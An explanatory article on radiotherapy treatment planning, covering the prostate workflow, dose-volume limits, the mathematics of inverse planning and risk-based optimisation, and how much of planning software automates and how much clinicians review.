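# Clinical trade-offs in automated radiotherapy planning and the role of human review

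## What is a radiotherapy plan, and why does it involve a compromise?

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often high-energy X-rays that a machine outside the body aims at the tumour. The radiation damages the DNA of the cells it passes through, and a cell with enough damage dies or stops dividing. More than half of people with cancer have radiotherapy at some point, as Chow notes in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026).

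A radiotherapy plan is the set of machine settings for one patient (the direction and shape of each beam and the amount of radiation it delivers), together with a map of the dose those settings will produce in the body. Dose is the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, measured in gray (Gy), where one gray is one joule per kilogram. A plan should give the tumour a high dose and the rest of the body a low dose. No plan fully achieves both, so every plan involves a decision about how much of one aim to give up for the other. Clinics have used computers to calculate dose since the 1970s. Newer software produces the whole plan, including that decision, for a clinician to approve.

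### From scan to treatment

A man has cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate, a small gland below the bladder and directly in front of the rectum. His radiation oncologist, the physician in charge of the treatment, has recommended radiotherapy. His first appointment is for a CT scan. Radiation therapists, who run the scanners and treatment machines, lay him in the position he will hold at every session. The scan records his anatomy and the density of each tissue, which the planning software will use to calculate where the dose goes. Some patients also have an MRI because it shows soft tissue more clearly.

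The next step is contouring, which means outlining the target and the nearby organs on the scan, slice by slice. The healthy organs that the radiation could damage are called organs at risk. For a prostate patient they include the rectum, the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) timed contouring and the later steps for 22 consecutive patients at Heidelberg University Hospital. A deep-learning program there outlines the organs at risk and technologists correct the outlines where necessary, which took them 20 minutes on average. The radiation oncologist then reviews the organs and draws the clinical target volume (CTV), which is the visible tumour plus any tissue suspected of containing cancer cells. For this man it is the whole prostate, perhaps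 with the seminal vesicles behind it if his risk is higher. The physician's part took 37 minutes.

The prostate moves by some millimetres from day to day as the bladder and rectum fill and empty, and no patient can lie in exactly the same position twenty times. The software therefore expands the CTV by a margin to create the planning target volume (PTV). The size of the margin comes from the clinic's planning directive, a document that lists its prescriptions, margins and dose limits for a type of case. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) used a prostate directive with a margin of 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 6 mm in every other direction. The margin is already a compromise between covering the prostate and sparing the rectum, made before anyone considers the beams.

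The radiation oncologist also prescribes the total dose and the number of fractions, or treatment sessions. Splitting the dose gives healthy tissue time to repair itself between sessions. Some of the Heidelberg patients received 60 Gy in 20 fractions of 3 Gy, and others received 76.5 Gy in 34 fractions of 2.25 Gy. Larger fractions do more damage per gray, so the treatment with the lower total dose is not proportionally weaker.

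The planner then works out how the machine will deliver the dose. In American hospitals the planner is usually a medical dosimetrist, a specialist in planning, while at Heidelberg it is a technologist. The machine will circle the patient while thin metal leaves slide in and out of the beam to reshape it. Each Heidelberg plan had two full circles with settings every 4 degrees, or about 180 beam positions, each with its own leaf pattern and output. That is too much to choose by hand, so planners use inverse planning, in which they state the dose they want and software searches for settings that come close to it. They review the result, adjust what they asked for and run the search again. For the Heidelberg plans, this took 31 minutes on average.

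To predict the effect of a group of settings, the software divides the body into small boxes and uses the densities from the CT scan to calculate how much energy the beams leave in each. The result is the dose map that people review. The radiation oncologist judges whether the plan is right for this patient. A medical physicist, who is responsible for the accuracy of the machines and calculations, then checks whether the dose matches the prescription, the outlines make sense, and the plan keeps to the limits. Clinics commonly also run the plan on the machine with a measuring device in the patient's place. Finally, the therapists make their own checks, position the patient on the table, take an image to line him up, and deliver the first fraction.

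From the outlining of organs to a finished plan, the Heidelberg staff needed 87 minutes on average, with a range of 70 to 130.

### How to read a dose limit

A dose map contains too many numbers to judge one at a time, so reviewers view it as coloured bands over the scan. They also use a dose-volume histogram, a curve showing, for each dose, the share of a structure that receives at least that much. For example, if the software divides the rectum into 1,000 equal boxes and 310 of them receive 48 Gy or more, the rectum's curve passes through 31% at 48 Gy.

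Court and colleagues' directive has a limit at exactly that point. "48 Gy to at most 35% of the rectum" means that no more than 35% of the organ may receive 48 Gy or more. That is the mandatory figure, and beside it stands an optimal one of 27%. A plan at 31% is therefore allowed, though a planner would want to see whether it could go lower. The directive has seven such points for the rectum, and the whole curve has to pass beneath them:

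| Dose to the rectum | Largest share of the organ, mandatory | Largest share, optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Gy | 80% | 70% |
| 32 Gy | 65% | 51% |
| 40 Gy | 50% | 38% |
| 48 Gy | 35% | 27% |
| 52 Gy | 30% | none |
| 56 Gy | 15% | none |
| 60 Gy | 3% | 1% |

Limits for the target, by contrast, usually specify a share of the volume and restrict the dose it receives. D98% is the dose that at least 98% of a structure receives. With a prescription of 60 Gy, the directive requires a D98% of at least 57 Gy in the prostate PTV, so at least 98% of the target must get at least 95% of the prescribed dose. This is the usual way to express target coverage. D50%, the median dose, must be within 1% of 60 Gy, and D2%, which is close to the maximum dose, must not exceed 64.2 Gy.

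The curve does not show where in an organ the dose falls. Two plans with the same rectal curve can put the highest dose in different parts of the rectum, so reviewers still go through the slices.

### Why the aims conflict

The back of the prostate lies against the front wall of the rectum, so extending the target 4 mm backwards usually takes in some of that wall. The overlapping tissue belongs to two structures with opposite requirements. As part of the PTV, nearly all of it should receive at least 57 Gy. As part of the rectum, it counts towards the 15% that may receive 56 Gy or more. If much more than 15% of a man's rectum falls inside the PTV, no plan can satisfy both rules. Even with a smaller overlap, about half of the PTV has to receive 60 Gy or more but only 3% of the rectum may, so the planner has to place the lower-dose half of the target against the rectum.

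In three of the 22 patients that Neugebauer and colleagues studied, the automatically drawn target overlapped an organ, and covering the target conflicted with the clinic's dose limits. Physicians rejected the automated plan for all three. For one of these men, they also rejected the staff's plan because they wanted the organ better protected.

Even without overlap, treating the tumour would conflict with sparing healthy tissue. X-rays deposit energy all along their path, in front of the tumour and behind it, and the dose cannot drop from 60 Gy to zero within a few millimetres. Aiming beams from all around the body lowers the dose along any single path, but gives a little radiation to a large volume of healthy tissue.

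A planner could live with all this if some dose were enough to cure every tumour and still harmless to every rectum. Biology does not offer one. For tumours, a simple model shows why. Say that a tumour contains *N* cells capable of regrowing it and that a share *s* of them survives each fraction. After *n* fractions the average number of survivors is *N* × *s*ⁿ, and if cells die independently of one another, the chance that none is left is

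chance of tumour control = exp(−*N* × *s*ⁿ)

In an invented example, a tumour has ten million cells, and half of the remaining cells survive each 2 Gy fraction. After 40 Gy, about ten cells remain on average, and the chance of tumour control is almost zero. It rises to 30% at 46 Gy, 74% at 50 Gy, 93% at 54 Gy and 99% at 60 Gy. Plotted against dose, the chance of control forms an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The curve is less steep for real groups of patients because their tumours differ in size and sensitivity to radiation.

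The risk of a complication, such as lasting bleeding from the rectum, also follows an S-shaped curve. An organ can cope with losing some of its cells, but how many varies between patients. The risk also depends on how much of the organ is irradiated, so the rectal limits specify what share of the rectum may receive each dose. For treatment to be worthwhile, the complication curve must lie mostly to the right of the tumour curve, at higher doses, but the two generally overlap. In the invented example, raising the dose from 50 to 54 Gy adds 19 percentage points of tumour control, while the next 6 Gy add only 6 points. If the complication curve starts to climb steeply between 54 and 60 Gy, the added risk may outweigh the benefit of the extra dose.

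Whether a higher dose to the tumour is worth the added risk of bleeding depends on how bad a recurrence is compared with years of bleeding, and clinicians differ on that value judgement. Nobody knows how the chances of recurrence and bleeding change with dose for an individual patient either. Directives therefore use dose limits as a substitute, such as a limit on the share of the rectum receiving at least 48 Gy, which staff can check on a screen, unlike the probability of bleeding.

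### How much of the chain software can run

The simplest form of automation takes over one step. For example, a program outlines the organs, a technologist corrects the outlines, and people do the remaining steps as usual. The person who does the next step sees the program's output before anything else depends on it.

Software can also run every planning step, with a single review at the end. At Heidelberg, a member of staff chose the patient's risk profile and dose scheme, and a script then contoured the scan and produced a plan without further human input, in 9 minutes on average. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* (2025) describes an earlier workflow of this kind, which takes a single mouse click and about 10 minutes. Court and colleagues worked with a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system for clinics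 in low- and middle-income countries. A user fills in a form with the targets, the prescription and the margins, someone with a radiation oncologist's rights approves the form, and the software does the rest from the CT scan. These workflows are not quite fully automated, since people still supply the inputs at the start. The reviewer then has to check the outlines, margins and dose all at once, possibly without having created any of them.

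A clinic could in principle go further and treat patients without anyone looking at their individual plans, relying on testing the system beforehand and monitoring afterwards. This differs from a fast final review, although people call both "full automation".

Aviation went through a similar change when autopilots took over much of the flying and pilots became supervisors. In *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?*, a European working group (Callens, Malone and colleagues, 2024) draws on that experience to propose a taxonomy of the levels of automation found in radiotherapy, with the implications of each for human involvement. The group expects some of the same problems to occur in radiotherapy, including complacency, overreliance and "attention tunneling", in which a person fixes on one thing and misses the rest.

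The group came out of a 2023 workshop in Turin held by the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO). According to ESTRO's account, the 31 participants discussed whether a person should intervene between contouring and planning, only at the very end, or not at all. Most were reluctant at first to involve a person only at the end, but by the second day views had shifted, and some had concluded that human intervention only made things worse. A likely reason was a risk exercise in which the most severe mistake identified was a person starting the wrong automated protocol. The opinions of a small, enthusiastic group after two days of discussion are weak evidence, but they do show that specialists disagree about whether a person should intervene between contouring and planning.

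*Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026) is a published debate between two medical physicists about whether planning systems should minimise human intervention. Carlos Cardenas argues that they should and Joseph Harms argues that they should not, but neither defends unsupervised planning. Cardenas wants to get rid of the repeated trial and error in each case, while people still define the prescription and the limits and approve the plan. Harms wants experienced planners to keep working with the software, partly because that is how they learn where it fails.

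### How far clinics have got by 2026

Automated contouring is common, while automated planning is in routine use at some hospitals and absent from many others. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 radiation oncology professionals in the second half of 2025. Of the 68 who used AI, 88% used it for contouring and 24% for treatment planning. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a conference, so the figures for the whole profession are probably lower. In *Contouring in transition* (2025), a survey in German-speaking countries, about two thirds of 163 respondents had AI contouring in routine practice.

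The gap looks narrower in the Netherlands. For a study in the ESTRO (2026) abstract book, researchers interviewed staff at 18 Dutch radiotherapy centres. Staff reported success with automated contouring at eleven centres and with automated planning at seven.

The use of automated planning is hard to count partly because the term covers both old and new methods. Chow puts knowledge-based planning, which uses a clinic's past plans to guide new ones, among the most mature applications of AI in the field. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, describe widespread clinical use of AI planning as still limited. Their account is easier to reconcile with Chow's because they add that the clinics that do use AI planning rely on simple methods, while more advanced methods mostly stay inside the large academic centres that built them. A survey about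 AI may also miss planning scripts that contain no machine learning.

*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (2026) covers 500 consecutive head and neck plans that a clinic produced with its script between April 2020 and March 2023. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) reports that a tool in clinical use for prostate and whole-pelvis treatment produces plans that need only minor adjustments. At the Catharina hospital in the Netherlands, AI now drafts complete plans and a radiation oncologist checks every one, according to a trade news report, Skipr's *AI maakt behandelplannen radiotherapie in Catharina Ziekenhuis* (2026). A breast cancer plan there takes about 85 minutes on average. Eva Beek, a researcher at the hospital, says AI could cut this to 20 to 25 minutes, with roughly 70 to 86% of patients needing no change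 to the proposed plan. Since the average is still 85 minutes, most breast cancer patients there presumably don't get the faster planning yet.

Automated planning is most firmly established in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff remake the plan from that day's images while the patient lies on the treatment table. Harms calls automated planning an integral part of that workflow. Because the patient has to stay in position, the planning has to be done within minutes, as Chow points out. A Heidelberg planner using conventional methods spends about half an hour on that step.

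## How does inverse planning turn the compromise into mathematics?

The software compares plans by giving each one a single number, the score, based on the planner's description of the wanted dose. A search algorithm, the optimiser, looks for the machine settings with the lowest score. The compromise between tumour and organs therefore depends on how the score is calculated, which the planner has to decide before seeing any dose map.

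### The dose equation and the score

The software divides each beam into a grid of narrow beamlets, 5 or 10 mm wide, and treats the intensity of each one as a separate unknown. The boxes that make up the dose map are 2 to 4 mm across. A typical problem has about 10,000 beamlets and a million boxes, according to Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*. Let *x* be the list of beamlet intensities and *d* the list of doses to the boxes. Doubling a beamlet's intensity doubles the dose it leaves in every box, and the doses from different beamlets add up, so

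*d* = *Ax*

Here *A* is a table with a row for each box and a column for each beamlet. Each entry is the dose that one beamlet, at an intensity of 1, delivers to one box. The equation is an approximation, as *Efficient Radiation Treatment Planning based on Voxel Importance* (2024) notes, but it makes the dose quick to recalculate whenever the optimiser changes *x*.

Beam intensities cannot be negative, because a beam can only add dose. Much of the difficulty comes from this condition. If negative intensities were possible, an optimiser could give the prostate 60 Gy and then subtract whatever dose had reached the rectum.

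The planner next chooses a penalty for each structure. For a target this is often the average, over all its boxes, of the squared shortfall below the prescribed dose. For an organ it is the average squared excess above some level, and planners often set that level to zero so that every gray counts. The score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × (target underdose) + *w*₂ × (rectum overdose) + *w*₃ × (bladder overdose) + …

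The weights *w* set how much each penalty counts relative to the others. *Multi-criteria optimization and decision-making in radiotherapy* (Breedveld, Craft and colleagues, 2018) reports that a real plan balances 10 to 30 criteria, many of them closely correlated.

Squaring makes large errors count for more than small ones and keeps the mathematics simple, but it has no particular basis in biology. One target box that is 20 Gy short adds 400 to the sum, the same as 100 boxes that are each 2 Gy short. In the invented tumour described earlier, where half the remaining cells survive each 2 Gy, the 100 boxes would each contain twice as many living cells as planned. The single box would contain about a thousand times the planned number, which is far worse for the chance of a cure.

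### Two beams, two organs

A case small enough to solve by hand shows what the weights do. Two beams reach a target from different sides. Beam 1 gives the target *x*₁ gray, beam 2 gives it *x*₂ gray, and together they must give it 60. On the way, beam 1 crosses organ 1 and leaves 0.6*x*₁ there, while beam 2 crosses organ 2 and leaves 0.5*x*₂. If the penalty for each organ is its squared dose, the score is

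*w*₁(0.6*x*₁)² + *w*₂(0.5*x*₂)²

and it is lowest where 0.36*w*₁*x*₁ = 0.25*w*₂*x*₂. With equal weights, that means 24.6 Gy from beam 1 and 35.4 Gy from beam 2. Organ 1 then receives 14.8 Gy and organ 2 receives 17.7 Gy. Doubling organ 1's weight shifts the balance to 9.3 Gy for organ 1 and 22.3 Gy for organ 2.

Neither plan is mathematically better than the other. Each gray moved from beam 1 to beam 2 lowers the dose to organ 1 by 0.6 Gy and raises the dose to organ 2 by 0.5 Gy, whatever the starting split. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no objective can improve without another getting worse, so every split of the 60 Gy is Pareto-optimal here, including those that use only one beam.

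Minimizing the total organ dose also involves a choice of weights, because adding the two doses assumes that a gray does equal harm in both organs. The total is lowest when everything goes through beam 2, which gives 30 Gy to organ 2 and none to organ 1. But this result is sensitive to that assumption. If a gray in organ 1 did less than five sixths of the harm of a gray in organ 2, total harm would be lowest with all 60 Gy delivered through beam 1.

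However, mathematics can eliminate bad plans. Suppose a third beam crosses both organs and leaves 0.6 of its target dose in organ 1 and 0.5 in organ 2. Any plan that uses this beam can be improved, because moving its dose to beam 1 would reduce the dose to organ 2 without raising the dose to organ 1 or lowering the dose to the target. An optimiser finds such improvements among thousands of beamlets, which a person could not do. Minimising a weighted sum in which all the weights are positive always gives a Pareto-optimal plan, but the weights determine which one. Some software computes many of these plans and lets a physician move between them, while other software works through a ranked list of goals.

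### Constraints and objectives

The requirement that the two beams add up to 60 Gy was a constraint, a limit that the optimiser may not break. The organ doses were objectives, which it improves as far as it can and may trade against each other. In the prostate directive quoted earlier, the mandatory figure, 48 Gy to at most 35% of the rectum, is a natural constraint, while the optimal figure of 27% works better as an objective. Craft complains that people in radiotherapy planning often do not make this distinction.

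It matters most for target coverage. Take a single beam that gives the target *x* gray and an organ 0.6*x*, and suppose that coverage is only an objective:

minimise (60 − *x*)² + *w*(0.6*x*)²

The answer is *x* = 60/(1 + 0.36*w*). At *w* = 0.1 the target receives 57.9 Gy, and at *w* = 1 it receives 44.1 Gy, which would be useless as a treatment. Any weight above about 0.15 takes the target below the 57 Gy that the directive requires. Every positive weight leaves the target short of 60 Gy because the penalties are squared. Halving a small shortfall quarters its penalty but only about halves the reduction in the organ's penalty, so if the shortfall is small enough, that reduction is larger than the shortfall's penalty.

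Planners can make coverage a constraint, and perhaps the organ limits as well, but constraints can contradict each other, as they do when too much of a man's rectum lies inside the planning target volume. An optimiser that may not break any of them then cannot return a plan. In practice, planners therefore turn constraints into objectives and look for the best trade-off among them, as Maass, Kim and Aravkin (2019) describe in *A nonconvex optimization approach to IMRT planning with dose-volume constraints*. However, optimising a weighted sum of objectives can violate a limit slightly in return for a gain elsewhere, even if the clinic regards that limit as absolute. A weighted sum therefore cannot make a sharp trade-off, according to Breedveld, Storchi and colleagues (2007) in *A novel approach to multi-criteria inverse planning for IMRT*. They kept a few constraints hard and let their software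 relax the others in order of priority.

Planners also have to watch for objectives that stop affecting the plan too early. If the rectum penalty counts only dose above a set level, it falls to zero once the dose is below that level, and reducing the dose further does not improve the plan's score. The rectum may then end up exactly at the limit when it could have received much less.

### Why planners tune the weights by trial and error

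A planner cannot look up the weights or ask a physician for them, because they do not express a clinical trade-off such as how many cases of bleeding are as bad as one recurrence. A quadratic penalty is measured in squared gray, so the weights set how many squared gray of excess in the bladder offset one in the rectum, and nobody has a clinical opinion about that. For rectal cancer, Breedveld and colleagues used importance factors of 100 for the target, 10 for the bowel, 5 each for the bladder and colon, and 1 for the rest of the body. These factors rank the structures, but the bowel is not twice as important as the bladder in any sense that a patient would recognise.

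The same weights also have different effects in different patients. In the two-beam case, equal weights gave organ 1 the lower dose. In a second patient, beam 1 only grazes organ 1 and leaves 0.3 of its dose there instead of 0.6. Equal weights then give 13.2 Gy to organ 1 and 7.9 Gy to organ 2. Organ 1 now gets the higher dose because the optimiser sends more dose through beam 1 when a smaller share of it reaches organ 1.

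In Eclipse, a widely used commercial planning system, the user enters a "priority" for each objective. The program converts this priority into a weight through a non-linear function (Fogliata, Thompson and colleagues, 2017, *On the gEUD biological optimization objective for organs at risk*), so doubling a priority does not necessarily double the weight.

So planners guess the weights, run the optimiser, look at the dose-volume histogram, raise the weight of whatever looks bad and run it again. In a difficult case the physician then asks for changes, and planner and physician go back and forth until the plan is satisfactory or, as Craft says, time runs out. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (2025) reports that this trial and error takes hours per plan, well above the half hour that the Heidelberg staff needed for a prostate plan.

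The result depends on who did the guessing and for how long. *Personalized Treatment Planning Automation in Prostate Cancer Radiation Oncology* (Cilla, Romano and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of 219 patients from a prostate cancer trial, RTOG 0126. The plans of 42.9% of these patients carried an excess risk of rectal complications of at least 5%, and for 9.1% the excess was at least 10%. Replanning lowered the predicted risk without loss of target coverage, so the original plans were not Pareto-optimal. The risks are model estimates, but they were consistent with the complications that patients in the trial actually had.

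### Limits that make the search harder

An optimiser can find the lowest score more easily if the problem is convex. This requires a bowl-shaped score and a convex set of allowed plans, meaning that the average of any two allowed plans is also allowed. A plan that no small change can improve is then the best plan overall. Limits on an organ's maximum or mean dose keep the problem convex.

Two plans can each meet a dose-volume limit while their average breaks it. If a rectum is modelled as two boxes and no more than half of it may exceed 20 Gy, a plan that gives the boxes 50 and 10 Gy passes, and so does one that gives them 10 and 50. The average of these plans gives both boxes 30 Gy and fails. Maass and colleagues work through a similar case with one prostate box that should receive 81 Gy, two rectum boxes and two beamlets. On a graph of the two beamlet intensities, the allowed region is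 L-shaped. Each arm contains the plans that let one particular rectum box exceed the limit, and each has its own best plan. An optimiser that improves the plan in small steps can settle on the worse of these two, because every path to the better one first makes the plan worse.

Trying every possible choice is easy with two boxes, but if the rectum has 1,000 boxes and 350 of them may exceed the limit, the number of choices has about 280 digits. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is sure to solve every large case in a reasonable time.

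This problem is less serious than it sounds. Craft gives the example of treating the pancreas with a limit on the share of the stomach that may receive 40 Gy. Nearly every sensible plan meets the limit by confining the high dose to the part of the stomach nearest the pancreas, so averaging two such plans will very probably give a third that also meets it. Maass and colleagues cite several studies which found that a fast search from a good starting point ends close to the best possible plan.

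*A Convex Optimization Approach to Radiation Treatment Planning with Dose Constraints* (2018) also avoids the problem, by replacing the limit with a stricter one that is convex. A dose-volume limit counts the boxes that exceed a dose limit, so the count for each box jumps from 0 to 1 at that dose. The replacement uses a ramp that starts to rise below the dose limit, reaches 1 at the limit and keeps rising. The ramp never undercounts, so any plan that passes the new test also passes the old one. But the new test also rules out some plans that the clinic would have accepted.

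The machine creates a kind of non-convexity that is harder to handle. If a clinic wants plans with five beam directions, the average of two such plans may have ten. There are 8.3 million ways to choose seven directions out of 36, and the best intensities are different for each. Moving leaves cause a similar problem. If one setting opens a gap on the left of the beam and another opens a gap on the right, averaging the leaf positions puts the gap in the middle. This irradiates tissue that neither setting did, so the resulting dose is not the average of the two original doses.

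A common way round this is to optimise the beamlets first, as if the machine could deliver any pattern, and then find leaf movements that closely reproduce the result. The compromise the planner approves on screen may then get slightly worse in the conversion. Other programs optimise the leaf shapes directly, which makes the search harder.

### Equivalent uniform dose

Penalties on separate boxes take no account of how an organ works. The spinal cord can fail if any short stretch of it is destroyed, so its hottest point matters most. A lung or a liver consists of many units that work side by side and can lose some of them. Physicists call the cord serial and the lung parallel. The generalised equivalent uniform dose (gEUD) covers both with one formula. For an organ of *N* equal boxes with doses *d*ᵢ,

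gEUD = ((1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The result is meant to be the uniform dose that would do the same damage as the uneven one. When *a* = 1, it is the mean dose. As *a* grows, the hottest boxes count for more and the result approaches the maximum dose. For tumours, planners use a negative *a*, which gives the coldest boxes the most influence.

Suppose half of an organ receives 10 Gy and the other half 50 Gy. The gEUD is 30 Gy with *a* = 1 and about 46 Gy with *a* = 8. If another plan gives the whole organ 35 Gy, its gEUD is 35 Gy for any value of *a*. The uneven plan is therefore better if *a* is 1 and much worse if *a* is 8. Choosing *a* means making a biological claim about how well the organ functions after losing part of itself.

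There is little evidence for such claims. Earlier estimates of *a* for the bladder wall ranged from 1 to 8, so Pöttgen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) did every calculation with both values in *Fractionation versus Adaptation for Compensation of Target Volume Changes*. Fogliata and colleagues found no substantial collection of agreed values for planners to use.

They also showed how the choice of *a* affected the plan for one patient with head and neck cancer. In this patient, 16% of a parotid gland, which makes saliva, overlapped the target. When they raised *a* from 1 to 5 to 10, as a planner might to protect the gland, and left every other setting alone, the mean dose to the gland rose from 23.9 to 26.5 to 31.3 Gy and target coverage got worse. A high *a* makes the optimiser focus on reducing the dose to the hottest part of the gland, which here was inside the target and needed its dose.

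A gEUD objective with *a* = 1 measures the same quantity as a mean-dose objective, but the choice between them still affected the result. In a test object with an organ 2 cm from the target, the organ's maximum dose was 27.8 Gy with one and 31.9 Gy with the other. The vendor does not disclose how the optimiser works, so planners can only discover such differences by trial.

### Putting the risk itself into the score

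Dose limits and gEUD are stand-ins for what patients care about, which is whether the cancer comes back and whether the treatment injures them. Planners can instead include a predicted probability in the score. A risk model estimates the chance of a particular complication from the dose to an organ, often along with patient factors such as lung function. In 2013 Craft wrote that clinics rarely used such models to design plans because the data behind them were too poor. *Comparing local and global optimization reveals untapped hybrid potentials* (Ortkamp, Leininger and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimisation still relied mostly on dose-based stand-ins in late 2026.

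Risk-based objectives have two advantages. They allow for differences between patients, whereas a dose limit is the same for a man with healthy lungs and a man with emphysema. They also express the compromise as risks, which people can discuss. *Use of NTCP metrics to identify unbalanced levels of dose trade‐off* compares two sets of plans for lung cancer. In patients with large targets, optimising for risk cut the average predicted chance of a lung complication from 86.0% to 79.5% but raised that of a heart complication from 13.7% to 17.6%, while predicted tumour control stayed at 82.7%. The conflict remains, but a physician can argue about whether reducing lung risk by 6.5 points is worth increasing heart risk by 3.9 points.

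The weights in the score have no fixed clinical meaning. *Direct optimization of the probability of lesion origin in proton treatment planning* (2025) added a predicted risk of brain lesions to the score and adjusted its weight by hand until the risk came out near 30%, 20% or 10%. The weight required depended strongly on the mathematical form of the objective and was not proportional to the risk.

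*Bi-level Multi-criteria Optimization for Risk-informed Radiotherapy* (Schubert, Teichert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for the weight on risk that is meant to be easier to interpret. The researchers worry that clinicians do not trust risk models enough to let them override established dose goals, so they put risk on a lower level than the dose objectives. In the strict version, the software takes a plan that is Pareto-optimal for the dose objectives and looks for the lowest-risk plan that is no worse on any of them. That leaves little room to reduce risk, so they add a number, ε, which sets how much worse a dose objective may become for each percentage point of risk removed. When ε is close to zero, the dose goals always take priority, and when it is very large, risk counts like any other objective. The software computes the whole family of plans in one run, and planners can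 choose a larger ε for a risk model they trust more.

They tested this on 19 patients with lung cancer. The dose objectives covered the heart and spinal cord, and the risk was of symptomatic radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung. The predicted risk was on average 7.7 percentage points lower than in plans optimised for dose alone (range 0.3 to 20.1). The mean heart dose rose by 1.74 Gy, or roughly 0.2 Gy for each percentage point of risk reduced. Physicians can judge a trade-off expressed this way, unlike a weight on squared gray.

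Schubert and colleagues conclude that target coverage was maintained, and the D98% of the clinical target volume fell by only 1.2 on average. But it fell by 17.0 in one patient, 10.9 in another and 7.6 in a third. The paper gives these figures as percentages in its table and as gray in its text, but the three losses are large in either unit. In the patient who lost 17.0, predicted risk fell by only 2.4 points. The optimization problem included a constraint on target underdose, but the researchers adjusted the setup by hand for patients in whom the common version was insufficient.

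The predicted reduction in risk also comes from the model that the optimiser was minimising, so it was almost bound to appear. The researchers had fitted that model to 69 patients, using four factors: the share of the right lung receiving 5 Gy, the share of both lungs receiving 20 Gy, breathing function, and whether the patient currently smokes. The coefficient on the 20 Gy share is +2.21 for non-smokers, so their predicted risk rises with dose, but it comes to −1.01 for smokers, so their predicted risk falls as more lung is irradiated. Other studies have also found that smokers get less pneumonitis, but that doesn't justify giving them more radiation. The researchers noticed the problem and left current smokers out, but a subtler error would be much harder to notice. In a model used only to forecast risk, such an error would give some patients a wrong estimate, whereas an optimiser would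 act on it and send more dose into their lungs.

Risk models usually make the problem non-convex too, so the optimiser may stop at a plan with a needlessly high risk, with no sign that a better one exists. To measure how much this matters, Ortkamp and colleagues made 120 plans for 15 patients, half with a fast local search and half with a slow method designed to find the global optimum. In head and neck cancer the predicted risks were practically the same. In lung cancer the slow method lowered the predicted risk by 1.7 percentage points on average, but took 10 to 100 times as long. For the fairly simple models they tested, then, the choice of search method makes little difference to the patient, and the accuracy of the model matters far more.

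The most radical version does without a prescribed dose altogether. Kuhn, Spohn and colleagues (2026), in *A prescription‐free, radiobiology‐based framework for automated VMAT planning*, planned prostate treatment for 17 patients by maximising the chance of a cure without complications:

*P*₊ = *P*_B × (1 − *P*_I)

*P*_B is the predicted chance of controlling the tumour, and *P*_I is the predicted chance of injuring at least one organ. Because the commercial optimiser could not be changed, a second search program automatically adjusted its goals and priorities over 1,500 plans per patient. This automated the planner's trial and error, using a formula to score each plan. Predicted control rose from 99.2% in the plans the patients had received to 99.6%, and predicted injury fell from 3.0% to 0.14%.

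Part of that improvement probably arises because the new plans left out the safety margins for movement, while the clinical plans had margins of 2 to 6 mm, which push dose into the rectum and bladder. The rest depends on assumptions about where cancer cells are. The model used a density of 280 million cells per cubic centimetre in visible tumour and only 12,000 in the 3 mm rim around the prostate, so the dose to the rim dropped by more than 8 Gy. If some men have more cancer in the rim than that, it could recur. The researchers repeated the planning for four patients with other values for the tumour's sensitivity and found little change, but each time they refitted the cell numbers to the same expected cure rate, and they did not vary the organ models.

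*P*₊ is not neutral, even though it has no weights in it. When tumour control is likely and injury rare, one percentage point of injury cancels almost exactly one point of tumour control, and the formula counts lasting rectal bleeding, a damaged hip and a recurrence of cancer as equally bad. A man who would accept five more points of bleeding risk to gain two points of tumour control would get the wrong plan from it. Craft argued more generally in 2013 that even with perfect risk models, the preferable combination of cure and complications would still depend on the patient.

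## Where does clinical judgement set the goals, and do clinicians agree?

People using planning software still have to decide how to balance the chance of cure against the risk of complications, and they usually do so in stages. Only the final review looks like a choice between compromises, but by then the earlier steps have excluded most of the possible plans.

### The decisions, in order

The physician first decides what to outline. Under the prostate directive that Court and colleagues used, the target is the prostate and, depending on the patient, the seminal vesicles and the pelvic lymph nodes. Treating the nodes may destroy cancer that has spread there, but it brings the dose close to the bowel, which has its own limits in the directive. The outline of an organ also matters, because most limits are percentages of the organ's volume. If 21 ml of a 60 ml rectum receive 48 Gy, that is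 35%, exactly the mandatory limit. If a colleague counts another 15 ml of bowel further up as rectum, and none of it receives 48 Gy, the figure drops to 28% although the treatment is the same.

Clinical judgement also sets the margin and the prescription. The directive prescribes 60 Gy for the prostate, with a goal of at least 47 Gy in the vesicles and nodes. By the time reviewers see a plan, the margin is just part of the target's outline, and the physicists in Court and colleagues' experiment could not check it reliably.

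The clinic also decides which limits are mandatory. For the rectum at 48 Gy, the mandatory limit is 35%, not far above the optimal limit of 27%. For the heads of the thigh bones at 40 Gy, the mandatory limit is 50% and the optimal limit is 5%, so the mandatory limit excludes only very poor plans. The penile bulb, which planners try to spare to preserve erectile function, has only optimal limits, so a planner can exceed them without breaking a rule. In effect, the clinic has ranked erectile function below bowel and bladder function, and some of its patients might disagree with that ranking.

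Within the mandatory limits, someone still has to choose which organ to favour. Marks, Yorke and colleagues (2010), in *The Use of Normal Tissue Complication Probability (NTCP) Models in the Clinic*, call this the fundamental problem of treatment planning and say it has no objective solution. Modern techniques mostly move dose from one healthy tissue to another, and a moderate injury to the oesophagus does not mean the same to a patient as a moderate injury to the rectum.

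Marks and colleagues advise against giving up target coverage to protect an organ in most patients whom treatment could cure, because a recurrence is usually worse than a complication and often fatal. In one of their examples, lymphoma of the eye socket, 4 of 12 tumours recurred when physicians shaped the fields around the visible disease, and none of 12 recurred when they irradiated the whole socket. With so few tumours, the difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

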